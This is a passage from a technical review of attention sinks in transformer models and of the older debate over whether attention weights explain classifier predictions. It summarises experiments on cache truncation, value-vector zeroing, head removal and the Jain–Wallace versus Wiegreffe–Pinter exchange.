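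Fesser and colleagues found that gates had a different effect. They trained image models with and without a gate on the attention output and counted the sinks per image. A head counted as a sink if at least 90% of queries gave half or more of their weight to the same token. They also tried a separate pathway that combines all positions into one vector and adds it back to each position, along with a training penalty for using attention to do the same thing.

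| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Separate pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gate, separate pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Fesser and colleagues interpret these results as a shift from one kind of sink to the other. A gate gives heads a direct way to add nothing, and attention then carries more of the shared communication, unless the model has another way to share information.

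The increase in broadcast sinks is more reliable than the drop in no-op sinks because it appeared under every counting rule tested. The drop did not appear under the rule that every query must give the sink at least half of its weight, because the ungated model then has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, which leaves almost none for a gate to remove. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and even 3.80 sinks is only about 1% of the 368 heads counted. These counts identify broadcasts by the length of the value vector alone, so they do not show that gated models use sinks to pass on more information about the image.

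### Punctuation and the catch, tag, release mechanism

Punctuation can hold information about the text before it, even in a causal model. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, note that the first token is a sink in every prompt, while punctuation marks become sinks only in some prompts. They propose that such sinks work by "catch, tag, release". A sink catches a group of tokens by drawing their attention, and its value vector adds the same component, or tag, to each of them. The tokens keep the tag in the residual stream, where later heads can use it to find them.

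An earlier version of the paper, *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, includes a toy task that shows how a tag can be useful. The input is a list of numbers with a [SEP] token at a random position, and the model has to average the numbers after [SEP]. Each token starts as a vector whose second entry is for the tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$, and [SEP] starts as $(0, -s)$ for some large $s$.

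In the list 4, 7, [SEP], 1, 3 with $s = 100$, the numbers 1 and 3 give almost all their first-layer attention weight to [SEP], whose value vector is (0, 100). Adding this vector turns them into about (1, 99) and (3, 99). The numbers 4 and 7 come before [SEP] and cannot attend to it, and their second entries become 0. The second entry of [SEP] also becomes 0, because its own value vector cancels its initial −100. In the second layer, attention scores depend on the second entry, so the final position gives equal weight to 1 and 3 and almost none to the rest. The second layer's value vectors contain only the first entry, so the output is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2.

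[SEP] supplies the same vector for every list, but the tokens that attend to it vary. This is therefore another case where the attention weight carries information, and here the second layer clearly uses it. According to the abstract of the earlier version, tasks like averaging require the mechanism, but the theorem proves only that one particular choice of parameters solves the task this way. The later version describes a task that the mechanism can solve and reports that training produces the mechanism.

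The evidence from full-sized models mostly shows that the information is present. In the language model Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two attention sinks. After that head, tokens clustered by which sink they had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. Information about which sink each token had attended to therefore persisted, but the clusters do not show that later heads use it.

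In the later version, Zhang and colleagues report that probes can recover meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This information goes beyond which tokens belong together. A full stop after a statement can attend to the whole statement, so its value vector may differ between true and false ones. But the tag could also differ because the caught tokens give the full stop a different weight, and a probe on the tags does not distinguish between these explanations. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

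The earlier version does test, indirectly, whether the model uses the tags. Zhang and colleagues removed half of Phi-3 Medium's parameters with each of three methods. Wanda and SparseGPT destroyed some of the sinks, while OATS preserved them. On the MMLU test, the three compressed models performed similarly without worked examples in the prompt. As examples were added, up to five, the OATS model's advantage grew, and the SparseGPT model did not improve at all. This would make sense if the model used tags to keep the examples apart. However, compression changes much more than the sinks, so other damage could explain the difference.

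### Template tokens in an image generator

Default tokens that carry very little information when they enter a network can also acquire it inside the network. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. A separate language model encodes the prompt, formatted as a chat message. The resulting text tokens enter the image generator, where they and the image tokens can attend to one another. Five of the text tokens are template tokens that come after the prompt, such as the marker that closes the user's message.

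For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the image tokens' attention went to the five template tokens and only 2% to the prompt's two tokens. On a set of prompts averaging 82 tokens, the template received less total attention than the prompt, but about seven times as much per token.

The template tokens come after the prompt, so the language model could have stored information about the prompt in them. Li and colleagues averaged the template vectors over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the template vectors of 40 other prompts. The resulting images had a median similarity to the originals of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93. A few images lost the requested object, but making the generator follow the prompt more strongly largely corrected this. The template tokens therefore carry very little information about the prompt into the image generator.

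Blocking attention inside the generator gave a different result. When Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt, the model still drew an apple. When they instead stopped the template tokens from attending to the image tokens, blocking only the first layer had little effect, but blocking the first two made the apple disappear. They conclude that the image tokens take in the prompt's meaning in the first layer, the template tokens read it from the image tokens in the second, and later layers retrieve it from the template tokens.

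In another experiment, they ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt, turned the apple into a banana. Starting with those that attended most did not.

Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that the model uses information held in the template tokens. However, blocking attention to the image also makes these tokens attend more to text, which could damage their vectors in other ways. The copying experiment is less specific, because the heads that attend least to the prompt include many that mainly connect image tokens to one another. A more direct test would swap only the template tokens' vectors between the apple and banana runs, after the second layer.

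Li and colleagues also disabled 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how well the images matched their prompts. The score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 when they disabled the heads that attended most to the prompt, and to 69.6 when they disabled those that attended most to the template. They interpret this as evidence that the template heads are more important. However, disabling 288 random heads reduced the score to 51.3, so the heads that attended most to the template mattered much less than typical heads at this stage. The template tokens could still be important earlier, because the early steps, when all heads were active, determine the object.

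### Endpoint tokens in a robot policy

A token can carry information and affect the output without mattering much for the task. The robot model π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, each with its own token, and the robot carries out the first five before the model plans again. Earlier work had described the first and last action tokens as sinks because they attract extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that the excess was small. Together, the two tokens received 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4.0% under an even spread. The excess came from the model's position encoding and disappeared at most stages of planning when they removed that encoding.

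Attention to these tokens is not a no-op, since their value vectors are of ordinary length and each adds about 1.5 times as much to the output of attention as an average action token. Their content also varies between scenes and affects what the robot does. In two of three tests, replacing the endpoints' value directions with those from a different scene changed the executed actions more than the same replacement at two interior tokens.

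Still, the effect on success was small. The unmodified model completed 45.2% of 250 simulated household tasks. Replacing the directions of the endpoints' value vectors lowered the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on which scene the replacement directions came from. The same change at the third and fourth action tokens lowered it by 28.4 points. Part of this difference may arise because the robot executes the third and fourth actions but never the last.

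## What happens when default tokens are removed or altered

To establish what a model relies on, researchers must change one part of its computation and compare the predictions before and after. Attention maps, contribution measures and probes cannot establish reliance because they describe the computation without changing it. In studies of default tokens, researchers have changed the token itself, its value vector, the attention weight on it, or the whole head that attends to it. The results can look contradictory, since dropping the first few tokens of a long text can ruin a language model's predictions, but switching off heads that attend mostly to the first token often does little harm.

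### What each change does to a head

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three edits. Masking blocks attention to a token, so the weights on the other tokens increase to make up the difference. Value zeroing keeps all the weights and sets the token's value vector to zero. Value replacement also keeps the weights but replaces the value vector with one from another input.

The difference between masking and zeroing follows from the formula for the implicit gate. A head's output is $o = \alpha_0 v_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,\bar{o}$, where $\alpha_0$ and $v_0$ are the default token's weight and value vector, and $\bar{o}$ is the renormalised average over the other tokens. Zeroing the value vector and removing the token change the output by

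$$\Delta o_{\text{zeroed}} = -\alpha_0 v_0, \qquad \Delta o_{\text{removed}} = \bar{o} - o = -\alpha_0 v_0 + \alpha_0 \bar{o}$$

The extra term $\alpha_0 \bar{o}$ is the effect of placement, and it stays large even when $v_0$ is zero. If the default token has 95% of the weight and a zero value vector, zeroing that vector changes nothing, but removing the token makes the head's output vector 20 times as long.

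The table shows each change applied to the earlier example, in which the default token has weight 0.80 and value vector (−0.2, 0.1), the noun has weight 0.15 and value vector (3, 0), and the verb has weight 0.05 and value vector (0, 1).

| Change | Head's output | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.29, 0.13) | – |
| Default token's value vector set to zero | (0.45, 0.05) | 0.18 |
| Whole head removed | (0, 0) | 0.32 |
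| Weight on default token halved | (1.27, 0.19) | 0.98 |
| Default token removed | (2.25, 0.25) | 1.96 |

Removing the default token changes the output about six times as much as removing the entire head. A head can therefore be dispensable even if removing the token it attends to changes the output a lot.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and one way to save memory is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a book of 65,000 tokens in the Llama-2-13B experiment described earlier.

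| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Removing the first four tokens had a surprisingly large effect, but replacing them with line breaks helped, so the model mainly needed some token to be there. The original tokens' content hardly mattered, which is unsurprising because the first four tokens of a book carry little information about a passage tens of thousands of tokens later.

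The damage varied greatly between models. The next table shows perplexity on a longer collection of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No first tokens | First token kept | First 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

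Xiao and colleagues also compared a cache that keeps the first tokens with a slower method that keeps only the recent tokens and recomputes their keys and values. The slower method had nearly the same perplexity, even though it gives the model none of the book's opening. A model can therefore predict well without the first tokens, as long as it processes the remaining text as a new text.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* suggests why recomputing helps. The first position attends only to itself, and later computations detect and amplify the resulting signal. After two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the vector at the first position points in almost the same direction whichever token is there. The paper also cites evidence that a token in the middle of a text becomes a sink if it is blocked from attending to earlier tokens. Recomputing the recent tokens gives them a new first position and so a new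 sink. In a truncated cache, the oldest remaining token does not become a substitute sink because the model computed its keys and values while earlier text was still available.

A further experiment shows that a token can be essential without carrying any information about the text. Xiao and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters, including a standard one and one with the same learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the standard model had a perplexity of 27.87 and the placeholder model 1,235. Keeping the placeholder in the cache reduced the placeholder model's perplexity to 18.01. That model relied on its placeholder far more than the standard model relied on its first tokens.

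### Leaving out the start-of-text marker

Leaving the marker out of the input is much less disruptive than dropping it from the cache, because the model can form a new sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* tested this on texts of at most 64 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose by only 0.13, from 2.66 to 2.79. By comparison, dropping the first tokens from Llama-2-7B's cache raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 5.86. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the marker reduced the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 94% to 89% overall, but the share stayed at 95% from the third layer onward.

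Kiya and colleagues obtained a similar result by swapping the marker with the sixteenth token. In Llama 2 7B, 93% of heads had a sink at the first position before the swap and 92% had one there afterward, even though that position now held an ordinary token. A sink also formed at the marker's new position.

In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 87% to 2% without the marker, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The marker had drawn a great deal of attention, but on these short texts the model predicted no worse without it or the sink.

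These effects are small, whereas loss rose sharply when Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from the input of small models that had been trained with it always in first position. Llama 3.1 may have been trained on some sequences that began with ordinary tokens, as Xiao and colleagues report for Llama 2, and so may have learned to use any first token as a sink.

Adding markers can raise a model's loss more than removing one. With eight copies of the marker at the start of the text, Llama 3.1 8B's loss was 2.93, higher than with no marker.

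### Shrinking the value vector

Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the first token in place and multiplied its value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the sink is present. On 128 educational texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. This counts against the view that the token is inert and only absorbs unneeded attention weight, because shrinking its value vector should then have made little difference.

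Llama's beginning-of-sequence marker has the same value vectors in every text. If removing it harms the model's performance, the model relied on the presence of those constant vectors, not on information about the text.

The role of that vector is less certain. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think it cancels a drift that builds up from many small weights on other tokens, whose value vectors tend to point in similar directions. Their evidence uses a cone that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. Heads with small outputs produced vectors outside this cone, and setting the sink's vector to zero moved all of these outputs inside it. But this result is almost guaranteed mathematically, because without the sink's vector the output is a sum of the other value vectors with positive weights, and such a sum of vectors inside a cone stays inside it.

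A simpler explanation is that later layers have adapted to a constant vector that many heads add at almost every position, so removing it gives those layers unfamiliar inputs. Replacing the sink's vector with one of the same length in another direction would help distinguish this explanation from cancellation. If the model needs cancellation specifically, removing only the part of the vector that opposes the other tokens should cause most of the drop in performance.

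The damage may also come mainly from heads in which the first token is not a strong sink. Fu and colleagues found that zeroing the first token's value vector in Qwen3-8B was harmless when they did it only in heads with a strong sink, but harmful when they did it in all heads. The harm also depended on the task. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems stayed at 87.6%, while accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a passage fell from 75.0% to 61.0%. Repeating Cunningham and Muça Cirone's experiment only in heads with a strong sink would show whether the change is also harmless in those heads in Llama.

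Altering a default token can also change a model's output for the better. In the robot model π0.5, Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing the start marker's value vectors changed the planned actions considerably, so the actions depended on those vectors. Yet the change raised the success rate on household tasks by 13.2 percentage points in one run (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4) and 6.0 in another (0.2 to 11.8).

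### Raising the weight on function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a fixed amount to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. Only the punctuation marks are default tokens in the sense used here, but the experiment tests the general idea that a token matters more when it receives more attention.

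With the largest addition, 2.0, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The table shows the four models, the number of random seeds (repetitions with different random samples) and the outcomes.

| Model | Seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better at short distances, worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
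| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 percentage points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their internal vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. But one position can affect another only through attention, so the vectors' contribution cannot be separated from attention in this way. The results are at most evidence that extra attention does not help, and the reason could be that the words already received enough.

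Even that conclusion is tentative. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, not at 40 to 90, where the lack of an effect matters most. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from 1.12% to 1.39% of the weight in Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest addition they tried, 0.1, did the most harm. With only two seeds, this looks more like noise than an effect of attention. It is also unclear how directly the reported percentages reflect predictions, because the formula for "degradation" compares attention at different distances, although they treat the results as effects on the model's behaviour.

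To test the content of punctuation more directly, they also replaced the punctuation marks before a target word with line breaks and, as a control, replaced the same number of random content words. The target's probability fell by an average of 0.009 in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and 0.026 in OPT-1.3B. Replacing punctuation hurt prediction more than the control at only 1 of the 62 distances tested across the three models. However, a line break can also mark a boundary in the text, so the replacement may have preserved part of what the punctuation provided.

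### Removing heads dominated by sinks

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose attention heads to switch off by their average weight on the first token, but usually found more heads that a model can do without when they used other scores. The table shows the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, using first-token weight and using the best other score for each model.

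| Model | Chosen by first-token weight | Chosen by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Far more heads have a strong sink than were identified as removable by their first-token weight. In Barbero and colleagues' measurements, 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B had an average weight above 0.8 on the start-of-text marker. The two results come from different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of these heads are still useful. A head with a high average weight could be inactive at most positions but important at a few.

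First-token weight's especially poor results for OLMo 2 need a different explanation. To select the top 15% of heads in the Instruct version on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at a weight of just 0.077. Many of the selected heads may therefore have put little attention on the first token, so the result is weak evidence about heads dominated by a sink.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results from removing heads with high attention to the start-of-text marker, which had a negligible effect on MMLU accuracy in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. But the paper's definition of a sink head includes having almost no effect when removed, so the claim that sink heads are dispensable is partly true by definition.

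By contrast, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Among heads with similarly high attention to sinks, removing some improved performance and removing others reduced it. A head with high attention to a sink is more likely to be dispensable, but that attention alone is not enough to identify which heads are dispensable. This matters for methods such as SinkRouter, described in *BOS Summary*, which speeds up models by skipping the computation of heads dominated by sinks.

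### Why the results seem to conflict

The interventions test different kinds of reliance, and some put the model in a state that never occurred during training. Both differences affect how much an intervention harms the model's performance.

| Change | What it tests | How unusual for the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks in place of the first tokens | Content | Not very: the line breaks become a sink | Small |
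| Marker left out of the text | Presence of the marker itself | Depends on training | Small in Llama 3.1, severe in models always trained with it |
| Value vector set to zero | Presence, without placement | Moderately: the weights stay but a familiar vector is missing | From none to substantial |
| First tokens dropped from the cache | Presence and placement together | Very: no token can act as the usual sink | Mild in Falcon, catastrophic in Llama 2 |
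| Whole head removed | Whether the head's total output matters | Slightly, if the output was already small | Small for some heads |

Clark and colleagues found tiny gradients for attention to BERT's [SEP], which is consistent with this pattern. These gradients imply that zeroing [SEP]'s value vector would have little effect but, as explained earlier, they do not show whether BERT relies on [SEP] to keep weight off other tokens. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found no-op sinks whose value vectors could be zeroed with little harm, though removing attention to the sinks did harm the models.

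Some heads can be removed without harm, which is also consistent with the damage from dropping the first tokens. A head that is mostly off adds almost nothing, so the model can do without it. Dropping the first tokens instead removes the sinks of many heads across many layers at once, which switches those heads on at positions where they should be off.

The meaning of a large effect depends on how unusual the altered state is. The perplexity of 5,158 shows that Llama-2-13B relied on its sink in ordinary operation, because every cached key and value was computed with the sink available. But the model can work without those particular tokens, since recomputing the text without them restores good predictions. An unusual state can also make content seem more important than it is. In π0.5, masking the first and last action tokens or zeroing their value vectors changed the success rate by less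 than 4 percentage points, while giving the value vectors directions from another scene lowered it by up to 7.2 points. Misleading content can do more harm than no content, so damage from a replacement doesn't prove that the model needed the original.

These comparisons are between different models and tasks, so some of the variation probably has nothing to do with the type of intervention. Applying all five interventions to one model, on the same texts and with the same measure of loss, would show how much of the variation the type of intervention explains.

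### Discarding cached tokens by the attention they receive

Some methods save memory by discarding the cached tokens that have received the least attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that such methods, including H2O and SnapKV, may discard tokens that still matter, because attention does not track a token's contribution. Their experiment does not test this directly, because it raised the weight on tokens and did not discard any.

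The formula for removing a default token works for any token. If a token has weight $\alpha_j$ and value vector $v_j$, and $\bar{o}_{-j}$ is the renormalised average over all the others, discarding it changes the head's output by

$$\alpha_j \left\| \bar{o}_{-j} - v_j \right\|$$

The two factors in this error are the attention weight and the distance between the token's value vector and the average of the other tokens' value vectors. That distance can be large even when the token's own value vector is close to zero.

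| Token | Attention weight | Weight times vector length | Error if discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default token | 0.80 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| Noun | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Verb | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this example, attention weights give the correct order for discarding tokens. The norm measure better describes what each token adds, but it would discard the default token before discarding the noun, causing about four times as much error. A method that uses value vectors therefore needs either to measure this distance or to protect sinks explicitly. Su and colleagues report that many methods for compressing the cache deliberately keep sink tokens. Xiao and colleagues' method, which always keeps the first four tokens, allowed models to process texts of up to four million tokens without the collapse.

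Attention is a less reliable guide to which ordinary tokens can be removed. Two tokens with the same small weight can have very different value vectors. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected the sinks and removed the lowest-ranked tokens, ranking by their contribution weights did less damage than ranking by attention weights. Any score based on past queries can also underrate tokens that matter to later ones. A name near the start of a document may receive almost no attention until the user asks about that person, and by then the model may already have discarded it.

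## From one head's weights to the model's prediction

The dispute over whether attention explains predictions began in 2019 with text classifiers much simpler than today's language models. They had one attention layer, or at most two, just before the output. Because so little computation separated the weights from the prediction, the weights should have been easier to interpret as importance in these classifiers. But they were often a poor guide to which words mattered, and in some tasks punctuation received high weights.

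### Classifiers with one attention layer

Most of these classifiers use an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at each word. A bidirectional LSTM reads in both directions and joins the results, so the hidden state $h_t$ at word $t$ can contain information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum:

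$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The hidden states take the place of value vectors.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such models on movie reviews, news, tweets, hospital records, question answering and logical inference. They argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

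### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

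The table gives average values of $\tau$, with a range where the two classes differed. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
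| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, when chance would give 50%.

The much better agreement without context is partly built in. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is proportional to

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the word's input. Without context, a word affects only its own hidden state, so a single term remains and it contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In an LSTM, the word can affect every hidden state, so it can have a large gradient even if its own weight is close to zero. The weights describe how the model combines hidden states, and the mismatch arises when people read them as weights on words.

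Low agreement is not decisive evidence against attention, because the other measures are not a ground truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem and note that many unimportant words can add noise to $\tau$. However, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with the LSTM's weights, by more than 0.2 on average, and noise alone would not explain that gap.

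### Different weights, same prediction

For one negative movie review, the model's attention highlighted the word "waste", and the model output 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling the original weights at random among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

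Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the output changed little, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found alternatives close to that maximum.

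Hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the diagnosis and the model needs to attend to them.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how much of the attended material they had to remove before a classifier changed its decision. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. Some models attended to every word, and others combined words into sentences and then attended to the sentences. Serrano and Smith removed a word or sentence by setting its weight in the final attention layer to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to one.

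Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in the sentence-based LSTM-type models, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because those models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences. The result could partly reflect redundancy, since any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify the topic.

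Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose hidden states included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. With some combinations of model and ranking, the decision for the median document didn't change until nearly all items had been removed.

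Decisions changed much sooner when each hidden state drew only on nearby words, and sooner still when it contained no context. Without context, attention weights ranked items about as well as gradients or better. A recurrent network seems to spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so removing the state at an informative word leaves copies of its information in other states. However, the word-based models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate without context.

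### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to the alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

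An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the search for alternative attention weights only requires that they sum to one and give nearly the same output. With two constraints on 179 numbers, alternatives would usually exist even in a model whose weights described its reasoning perfectly. This objection applies less to random shuffling, which does not search for weights that preserve the prediction. If most shuffles barely change the output, the prediction does not depend much on which hidden state gets which weight.

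Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks need attention by training LSTMs with equal weights on every word. In the baseball-or-hockey task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. They excluded this task and another news task from further tests, reasoning that attention cannot explain much if the model does not need it.

A model may still learn to rely on attention weights that the task does not require. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, imposed equal weights on models that had already learned to use attention. This lowered F1 by 9.8 percentage points on the same baseball-or-hockey task. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with equal weights from the start, F1 fell by 0.8 points.

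Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starting points to find out how much the weights vary without deliberate manipulation. The weights were fairly stable for short movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied a lot for hospital records without diabetes. This makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

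Their fairest test of alternative weights was to train a complete adversarial model. It had to match the original model's predictions while producing different attention weights. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On four tasks, adversaries reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 while their predictions differed from the originals by only 0.014 to 0.036. Alternative weights therefore exist even under this stricter test, although making them more different usually cost more accuracy than the text-by-text search had suggested.

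Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a classifier that processes each word without context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help the classifier. The table shows F1 scores for the LSTMs and for this classifier. The adversaries here are more extreme, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Task | Original LSTM | Adversarial LSTM | Word-by-word, equal weights | Word-by-word, original weights | Word-by-word, adversarial weights |
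|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped in every task, so ordinary training does not assign them arbitrarily. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights for both kinds of movie review. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternatives are not equally good explanations.

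But the IMDb row also supports Jain and Wallace. The adversarial LSTM predicted as well as the original even though its weights were misleading about which words were informative. It could do so because its hidden states contained context. The word-by-word test shows whether the weights point to words that are useful for the task, not whether the LSTM relied on those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the existence of adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Their reply does establish that learned weights contain information about words, and that finding other weights with the same output proves little.

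### Punctuation and similar hidden states

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that LSTM classifiers can put a lot of weight on punctuation. On Amazon reviews, punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34.0% of the attention. They suggest that the hidden states at different words are too similar, and measure this with "conicity", the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

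$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

A conicity near 1 means the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in the trained LSTMs and from 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors.

To see why this matters, write each hidden state as the mean plus a deviation, $h_t = \bar{h} + d_t$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

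The weights affect only the second term. If the hidden states are (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), their weighted average has a first entry of 10 and a second between −1 and 1, whatever the weights. A large weight on a full stop may then mean only that its hidden state summarises the text about as well as any other.

Conicity does not account for which parts of the hidden states the classifier uses. If the classifier in this example used only the second entry, the weights would determine the prediction despite the high conicity. Tutek and Šnajder tested the classifier more directly by applying it to each hidden state alone. In a task with two news topics, the average probability for the predicted class was 0.887, and imposing equal weights lowered F1 by only 2.3 points. In a task on types of anemia, the average was 0.568, and equal weights lowered F1 by 21.6 points. The weights matter little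 when almost any single hidden state is enough for the prediction.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The other, which they call the Diversity LSTM, adds a penalty for conicity during training. The table shows the penalty's effect on the three datasets for which they report attention on punctuation.

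| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| Duplicate questions | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |

Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and decisions changed after fewer removals. These results are better signs of faithfulness than the lower weight on punctuation or human judges' preference for the new maps. Accuracy sometimes dropped more, as on questions about CNN articles, where it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%.

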